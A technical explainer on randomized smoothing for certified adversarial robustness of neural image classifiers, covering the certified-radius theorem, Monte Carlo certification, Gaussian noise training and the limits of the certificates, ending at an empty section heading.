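# Randomized smoothing certificates for neural classifiers: why plain smoothing is weak and how robust training improves it

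## How smoothing produces a certificate

Randomized smoothing is a technique for building classifiers, mostly image classifiers, whose answers provably stay the same under small changes to the input. It runs an ordinary neural network on many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise, and returns the class the network predicts most often. The size of the majority determines a distance, and a theorem guarantees that no change to the image smaller than this distance can alter the returned class. The theorem holds for every network, regardless of architecture or training, but the distance is short unless the network classifies noisy images correctly and very consistently. Much of the research on the technique therefore concerns how to train the network.

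The technique is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. In an image, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small sticker that makes a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a yield sign.

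Most defences against such attacks are empirical. Their designers train a network to withstand known attacks, then attack it and report how often the attacks fail. The most successful of these defences is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an empirical test can show only that one specific attack failed to find a harmful perturbation. A stronger attack may find one, and often has. Lecuyer and colleagues report that model distillation, an early defence, was broken soon after its publication, and that a new attack disproved the claim that ordinary camera movement would make adversarial examples harmless in practice.

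A certified defence comes with a proof that the prediction for a given input is constant within some set around that input, often a ball. The guarantee covers every perturbation inside the ball, including those from attacks not yet invented. It does not cover changes outside the ball, and a change that looks harmless to a person, such as a rotation, can lie far outside it.

Earlier certified defences analysed the network itself, which limited them to small networks. Exact methods, which determine whether a harmful perturbation exists within a given radius, had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations when Cohen and colleagues surveyed them. Conservative methods, which sometimes fail to certify a safe input, scaled to larger networks, but not to those used for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Smoothing avoids this limit because it uses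 only the network's outputs.

### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

The ordinary network is the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f is most likely to return when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise is independent in every coordinate, which for an image means every colour value of every pixel, and its standard deviation σ is the noise level. It is the same for all inputs. The top-class probability, p_A, is the probability that f returns its most frequent class on a noisy copy of x, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer at every point closer to x, in Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, than the certified radius

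R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that has a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. Similarly, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

All the probabilities add up to 1, so p_B can be at most 1 − p_A. Putting this worst case into the formula gives the simpler form that most work uses:

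R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

At a noise level of 0.5 it yields the following radii.

| Top-class probability p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 |

A network that is right on most noisy images gets only a small certified radius. Raising the correct class's share of the votes from 90% to 99% nearly doubles that radius.

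The simpler form certifies nothing when p_A is one half or less. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) stress in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that the two-probability form can still give a certificate. For example, if the top class gets 40% of the votes and no other class gets more than 10%, the two-probability form gives a radius of 0.26 at σ = 0.5. Such cases become more common at high noise levels, where the votes scatter over many classes.

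### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. On noisy copies of x, the base classifier returns A with probability p_A, which is above one half. An attacker moves the image by a perturbation δ. The noisy copies now come from a Gaussian of the same shape centred on x + δ, and the smoothed classifier still returns A as long as the base classifier returns A on more than half of them. We know p_A but not how the base classifier behaves on these shifted copies, so Cohen and colleagues look for the worst case, which is the classifier that returns A least often after the shift, out of all possible classifiers with this p_A. If that classifier still returns A on more than half of the shifted copies, so does the real network.

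Suppose the region of input space where a classifier returns A has weight p_A under the original Gaussian. Shifting the Gaussian by δ multiplies the weight of each point z by exp(δ·z/σ² + constant), which depends only on how far z lies along the direction of δ. Points far enough in that direction gain weight, and the rest lose it. Of all regions with original weight p_A, the one left with the least weight is everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, because it contains the points with the smallest factors. Any other region of equal original weight must leave out some of those points and include others from beyond the boundary, where the factor is larger, so it has at least as much weight after the shift. This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful statistical test.

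The worst classifier is thus a linear one, and the rest of the argument takes place on a line:

1. The boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x, because a share p_A of the noise falls short of that point.
2. Moving the centre of the noise towards the boundary by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖, reduces the probability of A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the inverse operation of Φ⁻¹.
3. This probability stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius.

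With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the worst-case boundary is 0.64 away, so class A keeps its majority under any shorter perturbation. For example, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves it with at least 75% of the votes, whatever the network. For more than two classes, the proof uses the same argument twice, to bound how much probability the top class can lose and how much a rival can gain. The two probabilities cannot be equal until ‖δ‖ reaches the two-probability radius.

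*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) gives a shorter proof of the same guarantee. The proof uses the fact that Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability of a class under noise, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the input moves.

The formula cannot be improved without further information, because the worst-case classifier has the given p_A and its smoothed version changes its prediction just beyond the radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that the bound is tight in general, meaning that for every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier is consistent with the given probabilities but yields a different prediction. The certificate depends only on the class probabilities. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the black-box property of smoothing and gives it as the reason the method applies to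 any classifier without modification.

The certified radius is tight over all classifiers with a given p_A, but a particular network's true robust radius, the distance to the nearest point where the smoothed prediction changes, may be much larger. The two radii are equal for a two-class linear base classifier. But Cohen and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional base classifier that returns one class inside a band around zero and the other class everywhere else. The band is narrow enough that the outside class wins the vote at every input, so the smoothed prediction never changes, yet the certified radius at zero can be arbitrarily small.

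The proof also depends on counting every noisy copy. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) considers a system that discards nine out of ten noisy inputs before the vote. If 90% of the remaining inputs get the same label, the probability that a noisy input is kept and gets that label may be only 0.09. The theorem controls this probability, so the prediction can change inside a radius computed from 0.9.

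### The bounds it replaced

Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first certificate of this kind, under the name PixelDP. They took it from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics from a database without exposing any single record. A randomized computation is differentially private if a small change in the database can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor e^ε, plus a small constant δ (here a number, not a perturbation). PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If the noise makes the network's output private in this sense, then no allowed perturbation can lower the top class or raise a rival by more than these amounts. The prediction is therefore safe whenever

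p_A > e^(2ε) p_B + (1 + e^ε)δ

The approach produced the first certified classifier for ImageNet, with 60% certified accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.1.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) replaced the privacy inequalities with the Rényi divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. They calculated the minimum divergence between the votes at two inputs with different winners. The votes cannot diverge more than the two distributions of noisy copies do, and the divergence between those distributions grows with the square of the distance between the inputs. A perturbation too small to produce the minimum divergence therefore cannot change the winner.

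Both bounds are correct but loose, meaning the smoothed classifier is always more robust than they guarantee. At σ = 1, with p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Lecuyer and colleagues' formula gives a radius of about 0.39, Li and colleagues' about 1.03, and Cohen and colleagues' 1.28. The classifier is the same in all three cases, so the improvement came entirely from the proof. Since Cohen and colleagues' bound is tight, later progress with the same certificate had to come from raising p_A. *RRISE* (2026) and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still start from their 2019 formula.

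### Estimating the radius by sampling

The formula needs p_A, which nobody can calculate exactly for a neural network. It can only be estimated, by sampling noisy copies of the input and counting how often the network predicts class A. Cohen and colleagues gave a procedure for this, called CERTIFY. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most widely used in the literature. With its standard settings, CERTIFY works as follows.

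1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as the guess for the top class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns the guessed class.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 99.9%, using the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for estimating a proportion.
4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the class together with the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

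The number of copies in the second step is the certification budget. The guess uses a separate batch because the class that wins a vote tends to get slightly more votes than its true probability would predict, so reusing those votes would overstate that probability. A hundred copies are usually enough for the guess, since most of the votes tend to go to one class. In the middle of the range, using the lower bound reduces the radius only slightly. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the guessed class, the bound is about 0.897, and at σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. The finite budget matters more near p_A = 1, because it caps the radius that can be certified.

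CERTIFY uses the simpler form of the radius, which needs only one bound. The two-probability form needs a bound on every class, and the permitted risk of error has to cover all of them. Dividing that risk equally among ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes each bound looser. Delattre and colleagues found that some earlier work had divided the risk by only two, and showed with a counterexample that this does not guarantee the stated confidence. Their own method groups the rare classes together, so the risk has to cover only a few groups.

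Cohen and colleagues also gave a procedure, PREDICT, that needs less computation and returns a prediction without a radius. It compares the two classes with the most votes and abstains if the split between them could plausibly have come from tossing a fair coin. Otherwise, it returns the class with more votes. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this abstention rule, because a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius may bring the vote close to a tie. PREDICT will then often abstain, even though the smoothed classifier's answer has not changed.

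"Certified" therefore has a statistical meaning here, because the theorem is certain but the sampling can fail. With a failure probability of 0.001, the lower bound exceeds the true p_A in at most one run in a thousand, and the radius may then be too large. This probability comes from the random draws of noise and does not depend on the attacker's skill. More samples or a stricter setting can make it as small as one likes. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten. Cohen and colleagues call results from CERTIFY "approximate" for this reason. When they computed a rigorous lower bound for a whole test set on ImageNet, the corrected curve lay almost exactly on the uncorrected one.

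### What a radius means on an image, and how to score a classifier

Radii here refer to colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. On the scale from 0 to 255, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.0 could change one colour value by 255, 100 values by about 25 each, 1,000 values by about 8 each, or all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image by less than 1 each. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to such an image has a typical length of about 194, some 300 times the radius of 0.64 certified when the top-class probability is 0.9. Cohen and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that the large random perturbation drowns out the small adversarial one.

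Researchers score a smoothed classifier by its certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 this is its clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs that no adversary has changed. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on noisy ImageNet pictures and smoothed it at σ = 0.5. The smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy of 57% and a certified accuracy of 46% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 29% at 1.5.

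Such curves often cross, with one classifier better at small radii and another at large ones. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) therefore also reported the average certified radius (ACR), the mean of the certified radii over the test set, with misclassified inputs counting as zero. The ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, and is 0.72 for the ResNet-50 above. It became a common way to compare training methods, although Sun and colleagues argue that gains on easy images raise it far more than gains on hard ones.

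## Why an ordinary network certifies little, and what training on noise repairs

Smoothing an image network trained only on clean images yields almost no certificates, because the noise moves every input far from the images the network learned to classify. Adding noise to the training images fixes most of this problem. But the loss function still gives the network very little reward for the near-unanimous votes that a large certified radius requires.

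### Noisy images lie far from clean ones

Gaussian noise changes each of an image's d colour values independently, typically by about σ. The squared changes add up to about σ²d, so a noisy copy lies about σ√d from the original. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072, and at σ = 0.25 the distance is about 14. Its standard deviation is only about 0.18, so practically every copy lies between 13 and 14.5 from the original. At this noise level, the standard certification budget cannot certify a radius of 1, yet the vote behind the certificate depends on how the network classifies copies about 14 units away.

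Cohen and colleagues describe natural images and their noisy versions as having "virtually disjoint support" once σ is moderately high, meaning that almost no picture could belong to both groups. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, but the noise shifts each colour value at random. A network trained only on clean photographs never sees noisy ones, so its training doesn't determine how it classifies them.

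*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares training with and without noise for a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. All the networks are smoothed at σ = 0.5, and the table gives their certified accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and training images | Radius 0 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 8.4 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
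| CIFAR-10, noisy | 63.4 | 58.4 | 51.8 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
| ImageNet, clean | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, noisy | 56.5 | 55.4 | 52.7 | 45.4 | 34.6 |

The clean-trained CIFAR-10 network does worse than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. This is possible because abstentions count as errors. The radii are small because the network can no longer classify the images, so the correct class rarely wins the vote.

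Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) reported a similar result earlier in *Denoised Smoothing*, a paper on certifying existing networks without retraining them. When they smoothed a standard ResNet-50 for ImageNet, its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4%, against 52% for a network trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, the figures at radius 0.25 were 7% and 59%. Salman and colleagues attribute the gap to standard training, which does not prepare a network for Gaussian noise, so p_A is small and the radius formula gives a small R. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gives the same explanation.

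The problem also occurs outside image classification. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to language models that sort records of network traffic into attack types. On one dataset with four classes, two models trained only on clean records had certified accuracies of 20.6% and 14.4% at a radius of 0.05, below the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on noisy records raised these to 76% and 68%. The results varied by dataset. On a second dataset, one of the clean-trained models still reached 57%, and on a third, the same fine-tuning failed.

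### Gaussian training

The usual remedy is Gaussian training. Whenever a training image comes up, the training program adds fresh Gaussian noise to it, keeps the correct label, and adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss. The noise level is normally the one intended for smoothing. The loss for an image x with correct class c, averaged over the noise, is

E[−log F_c(x + ε)]

F_c is the softmax probability of class c. The softmax, the last step of a classification network, turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

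Lecuyer and colleagues had already trained their networks in this way. Cohen and colleagues adopted the method and gave an argument for it:

1. The base classifier should return the correct class on as many noisy copies as possible. A natural objective is therefore the logarithm of that probability, log P(f(x + ε) = c), summed over the training images.
2. This probability is the average of a quantity that is 1 when the network is right and 0 when it is wrong. Gradient descent cannot work with such a quantity, because a tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves every answer as it was. Replacing it with the softmax probability gives a smooth approximation, log E[F_c(x + ε)].
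3. The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. This is Jensen's inequality, and here it gives log E[F_c(x + ε)] ≥ E[log F_c(x + ε)].
4. The right-hand side is the Gaussian training loss with its sign reversed. Reducing that loss therefore raises a lower bound on the objective in step 2.

The average loss on the noisy copies is never smaller than the loss of the averaged prediction. Suppose the correct class gets a softmax probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69, but the average of the two losses is 1.20. If each copy had given 0.5, both values would be 0.69. The bound is exact when the copies agree and loosens as they diverge, so Gaussian training already discourages disagreement to some extent.

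The bound is also practical because it is an average of separate terms, one for each noisy copy, so a single random copy per image gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The logarithm of an average can't be separated into one term per copy.

The averaged prediction E[F(x + ε)] is the output of a soft smoothed classifier, which averages softmax probabilities, whereas the certificate described so far counts votes. In a two-class problem, if the network gives the correct class a softmax probability of 0.51 on a noisy copy, that copy contributes a full vote to p_A but only 0.51 to the average. Step 2 is therefore an approximation, and the argument explains why Gaussian training should help but doesn't establish that it is the best choice.

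### The results of 2019

Cohen and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at each of four noise levels and certified the full test set. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
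| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

The zeros appear where the radius exceeds about 3.8σ, the most that 100,000 noisy copies can certify. Below that limit, more noise lowers the share of votes that the correct class needs. To certify a radius of 0.5, it needs about 98% at σ = 0.25 but only 69% at σ = 1. But more noise also makes the images harder to recognise, so much so that fewer of them meet the lower requirement at σ = 1. Gaussian training can do better than these figures. With four noisy copies of each image per training step, Sun and colleagues later certified 50% instead of 42% at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5.

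For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and ran the certification on 500 test images. The best certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5 (σ = 0.25), 37% at radius 1.0 (σ = 0.5), and 19% at radius 2.0 and 12% at radius 3.0 (both σ = 1). Clean accuracy, which would be 0.1% with random guessing, fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

At σ = 1, a classifier can tell 1,000 classes apart almost as often as the CIFAR-10 classifier tells ten apart, partly because its images have a higher resolution. Averaging every 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise but largely preserves the content of the picture. Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that any smoothed classifier for small images yields one for images with twice the width and height, which makes the same predictions at twice the noise level and has twice the certified radius.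 A larger image can therefore remain recognisable with more noise per pixel, even though its noisy copies lie further from it in absolute terms.

Gaussian training was enough for smoothing to beat the strongest earlier method in the comparison, a 2018 certified defence for CIFAR-10 by Wong and colleagues. With the same small network, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii, and with the 110-layer network it did so at every radius. Cohen and colleagues attribute the advantage with equal networks to the rival training method, which constrains the network so heavily that many of its weights go to zero, while Gaussian training lets the network use its full capacity. They conclude that smoothing reduces the unsolved problem of adversarial robustness to ordinary supervised learning, since the base classifier only has to classify well under noise.

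### When noise in training helps and when it harms

Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that training a network on the kind of noise later used to smooth it is not the right choice for every classification problem. They treated the training noise, α, and the smoothing noise, β, as separate quantities and studied how each affects clean accuracy after smoothing. Clean accuracy matters for robustness too, because certified accuracy can never exceed it.

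Pal and Sulam's theory covers two classes and assumes that training finds the best possible classifier. Without noise, that classifier returns the most likely label at each point, but training on noisy data makes it return the most likely label of the clean inputs that could have produced the point. They model this as a local average of the labels, which is correct only if the data are spread evenly around the point, because otherwise labels in crowded areas count for more. Smoothing then takes a second local average, over the classifier's answers.

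Whether the first average helps the second depends on how the classes are arranged in the input space. Suppose class 1 occupies several separate regions and class 0 occupies the space between them. The interference distance is, informally, the average distance between these regions, relative to the size of the input space. Pal and Sulam used two precise versions in their proofs. The lower interference distance is the smallest gap between any two regions, and the upper interference distance is the largest.

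Training noise does harm when the class 1 regions are far apart. Near the edge of a region, much of the neighbourhood belongs to class 0, so local averaging assigns part of the region to class 0. Smoothing also does this, and training noise makes it worse. Pal and Sulam proved this for spherical regions and noise drawn uniformly from a ball, when the smallest gap between regions is larger than the radii of both the training and smoothing balls. They also derived an upper bound on the additional error for regions of any shape. The bound rises with both noise levels, so without further knowledge of the data there is no guarantee that training noise will help.

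If the regions are near each other, training noise can close the gaps between them. Pal and Sulam show this with a one-dimensional example, given here with round numbers. Class 1 occupies the stretches from 0 to 2 and from 3 to 5 on a line, and class 0 occupies the rest. The test points are spread evenly between 0 and 5, and the smoothing noise is drawn uniformly from an interval of width 9.

- Without noise in training, the classifier learns the true regions. Class 1 covers a total length of 4, which is less than half of the smoothing interval wherever that interval lies. Class 0 wins every vote, and the smoothed classifier is wrong on 80% of the test points.
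- With training noise from an interval of width 3, every point in the gap has more class 1 than class 0 around it. The classifier learns a single region from 0 to 5. This region is long enough to win the vote at every point inside it, so the smoothed classifier is wrong only in the former gap, on 20% of the test points.

Training on noise no longer helps if the gap widens from 1 to 2, because the same amount of noise can't close it. Training then produces the same classifier as it would without noise, and smoothing that classifier again gives class 0 everywhere.

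Experiments on artificial data followed this pattern. Pal and Sulam placed discs of class 1 at random on a square, with a minimum gap between them. Training on noise never improved the smoothed classifier at the largest gap they report, but it did at smaller gaps, especially when the smoothing noise was strong.

They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at many finely spaced noise levels between 0 and 1, and smoothed each network with a range of noise levels. Training with some noise always gave better clean accuracy than training with none. The best training noise often differed from the smoothing noise, contrary to the common practice of setting them equal.

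Pal and Sulam take the first result as a sign that the classes in real image datasets lie close together. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has measured the interference distance of real images, and Pal and Sulam say it is unclear how to do so efficiently. The result also has a simpler explanation. Their theory assumes an ideal classifier that is right even at points far from any training image, whereas a real clean-trained network fails there because it has never seen a noisy picture. Training on noise would improve such a network whatever the distance between the classes. The theory does establish that training on noise also does some harm, which a well-chosen α can reduce.

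Cohen and colleagues varied the training noise while smoothing at σ = 0.5, and found that certified accuracy fell whenever the two noise levels differed. Too little training noise did more damage than too much. This result is compatible with Pal and Sulam's finding about unequal noise levels, because Cohen and colleagues compared certified accuracy at a few training levels, while Pal and Sulam compared clean accuracy on a fine grid. Equal noise levels are a reasonable default for certification, but there is no theoretical reason they should be optimal.

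### Why cross-entropy leaves the radius small

After Gaussian training, the network recognises most noisy images, but many of its correct predictions still have small radii. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the 2019 classifier was right on 66% of the test images but certified only 22% at radius 1.0. On the 44% that it classified correctly but could not certify at that radius, the correct class won with less than the required share of the vote, which is roughly 98%.

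Cross-entropy does little to close this gap, because the radius and the loss respond very differently to a rise in the top-class probability. The formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p) means that p = Φ(R/σ). The slope of Φ is the height of the bell curve, φ(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π), so increasing the radius by a small amount dR requires an increase in p of

dp = φ(R/σ) · dR/σ

Rearranging this gives the slope of the radius:

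dR/dp = σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p))

When p is near one half, Φ⁻¹(p) lies under the peak of the bell curve, where φ is about 0.4, and the slope is about 2.5σ. As p approaches 1, Φ⁻¹(p) moves into the tail, where the curve is so low that a tiny increase in the share of votes increases Φ⁻¹(p) a lot. The slope is 37σ at p = 0.99 and 297σ at p = 0.999, and Sun and colleagues note that it exceeds 1,000σ even closer to 1.

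The slope of the log loss, −log p, behaves in the opposite way. Its magnitude is 1/p, which falls from 2 at p = 0.5 to 1 at p = 1. The table shows the effect of four improvements in p at σ = 0.5, taking p as the probability of the correct class.

| Rise in p | Increase in certified radius | Reduction in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.095 |
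| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.38 | 0.009 |

The step from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about three quarters as much radius as the step from 0.6 to 0.9, but it reduces the loss by only about a forty-fifth as much. The step from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces the loss the most and adds no radius. Training that minimises the log loss therefore concentrates on images that the network gets wrong or is unsure about, and does little to turn a large majority into a near-unanimous one.

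Sun and colleagues measured this imbalance in a CIFAR-10 network trained with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5. For each image, they calculated the length of the loss gradient with respect to the network's weights, which measures how strongly the image affects a training update. The length averaged 22.67 for images with p_A below one half, more than twice the average of 10.10 for images with p_A above it.

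Sampling makes the last few errors even harder to remove. At p = 0.99, the network misclassifies one noisy copy in a hundred. If training draws one noisy copy of each image per pass through the data, a given image yields a misclassified copy about once in a hundred passes. On the other copies, raising the correct class's softmax probability reduces the loss but adds no votes. Sun and colleagues observe that Gaussian training can hardly find useful noise samples once p_A is close to 1.

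Cross-entropy's emphasis on difficult images is appropriate when the goal is to recognise as many noisy images as possible, but it makes the loss a poor proxy for the radius. Cohen and colleagues suspected that training could be improved, and suggested training the base classifier to maximise the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy at a chosen radius r. An image meets that criterion when the correct class has a probability above Φ(r/σ), which is 0.977 for a radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5. This gives gradient descent no direction to follow, because it is a yes-or-no condition on a probability that is itself a count of yes-or-no votes. A training method based on this criterion therefore needs smooth substitutes for both the condition and the votes.

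## Limits that training cannot remove

Training can raise the top-class probability p_A, but some limits on the certified radius would remain even with an excellent base classifier. They come from the number of noisy copies, the effect of noise on an image, and how little we can learn about the network from p_A. The sampling limit is exact, while the unequal accuracy across classes is a tendency that training on noise has reduced but not removed.

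### The sampling limit

Suppose the base classifier returns the same class for every possible input. The smoothed classifier then never changes its answer, so its true robust radius is infinite. CERTIFY cannot establish this from n noisy copies, even though all of them agree. If the top-class probability were p, the chance of n agreeing copies would be pⁿ. The lower bound on p_A is the value of p that makes this chance equal to the permitted risk of error, α. That value is α^(1/n), so the largest radius CERTIFY can return is

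R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

With the usual settings, α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the lower bound on the top-class probability is at most 0.99993, so the certified radius is at most 3.81σ. At σ = 0.25 the limit is 0.95, so certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is zero for any network. Cohen and colleagues observed that certified accuracy declines gradually as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero at this limit. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) call the drop a "certified accuracy waterfall".

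| Noisy copies (n) | Largest certified radius at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |
| 10,000,000 | 4.83σ |

Using ten times the usual number of noisy copies increases the largest certifiable radius by only about half a σ. Accepting ten times the risk of error increases it by about 0.1σ.

The limit reduces the certified radius most when σ is small compared with the true robust radius. Súkeník and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier, for which the certificate would be exact if p_A were known. An image at distance 1 from the boundary has a true radius of 1 at every noise level, but at σ = 0.1 CERTIFY can return at most 0.38.

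### The trade-off in the noise level

Increasing σ raises the limit but also hides more of the image. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) measured both effects on CIFAR-10 in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*. They trained networks with Gaussian noise at seven levels and smoothed each network at its training level.

| Noise level σ | Average certified radius | Mean radius, correctly classified images only | Accuracy on the worst class (%) | Accuracy on the best class (%) |
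|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 68 | 93 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 55 | 89 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 42 | 82 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 21 | 73 |
| 1.50 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 10 | 61 |
| 2.00 | 0.38 | 1.40 | 5 | 53 |
| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 1 | 41 |

As σ increases, the images that the classifier still gets right have larger certified radii, but there are fewer of them. The average radius over all images therefore peaks between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.

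Súkeník and colleagues separated errors from abstentions for classifiers evaluated by Cohen and colleagues' procedure. As σ rose from 0.12 to 1, accuracy fell from 81% to 47%, misclassifications rose from 15% to 24%, and abstentions rose from 4% to 29%. Abstentions therefore account for almost three quarters of the lost accuracy. In some of these abstentions, the correct class leads with less than half the votes, and the two-probability form of the radius could certify it without new training.

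### Shrinking regions and unequal classes

Smoothing can change the shape of a class's decision region, which is the set of inputs for which the classifier returns that class. If the region's boundary is a single flat surface, the region stays the same, because noise is equally likely to move a point on the surface to either side. A region of finite extent tends to shrink, because noise usually moves a point near its edge outside.

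In the simplest case, the region is a ball of radius R in d dimensions. Its centre has the best chance of keeping its class. A noisy copy of the centre lies about σ√d away, so once σ is larger than about R/√d, most copies fall outside the ball and no point in it has a certificate. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that the smoothed region disappears entirely when

σ > R√c/√d

where c is the number of classes. This condition is sufficient but somewhat cautious. For two classes and R = 1, they calculated that the region actually vanishes at σ = 0.651 in 3 dimensions and at 0.141 in 50 dimensions. The second figure is almost exactly 1/√50.

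Smoothing also affects decision regions that extend to infinity on one side but fit inside a cone. With two classes, every such region recedes from the tip of the cone under enough noise. With more classes, the cone must also be narrow enough, but this requirement is weak in high dimensions. For CIFAR-10, the angle between the cone's axis and its side only has to be less than 83.2°, where 90° would be a flat boundary. For an exact cone, the region recedes by a distance proportional to σ.

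Since colour values run from 0 to 1, every image lies within √d/2 of the uniform grey image at the centre of the input space. Mohapatra and colleagues put this radius into the formula and conclude that a class whose decision region lies within that ball loses all its certificates at σ ≥ 0.708, in any number of dimensions. Networks trained on noisy images evidently don't have such regions. At σ = 1, practically every noisy CIFAR-10 image lies outside the ball, so a class confined to it would get no votes, yet accuracy on even the worst class in the table was 21%. Gaussian training teaches the network to label points far outside the range of real images, and its decision regions extend there.

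Accuracy becomes very uneven across classes, although the theory does not predict that classes will vanish in practice. At σ = 0.12, Mohapatra and colleagues' classifier correctly classified 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles. At σ = 1, it correctly classified 22% of cats and 68% of ships. Súkeník and colleagues consider this unevenness a serious obstacle to using smoothing on people, for instance to sort them into categories.

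Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the disparity to geometry, with cats occupying compact regions that shrink and ships occupying regions that expand. Nobody has measured these regions in a real network. Some classes may instead be harder to recognise under noise, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 network without smoothing already had class accuracies from 78% to 96%. Whatever the cause, the gap widens from 26 percentage points at σ = 0.12 to 52 at σ = 1.

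### Does training on noise cure the shrinking?

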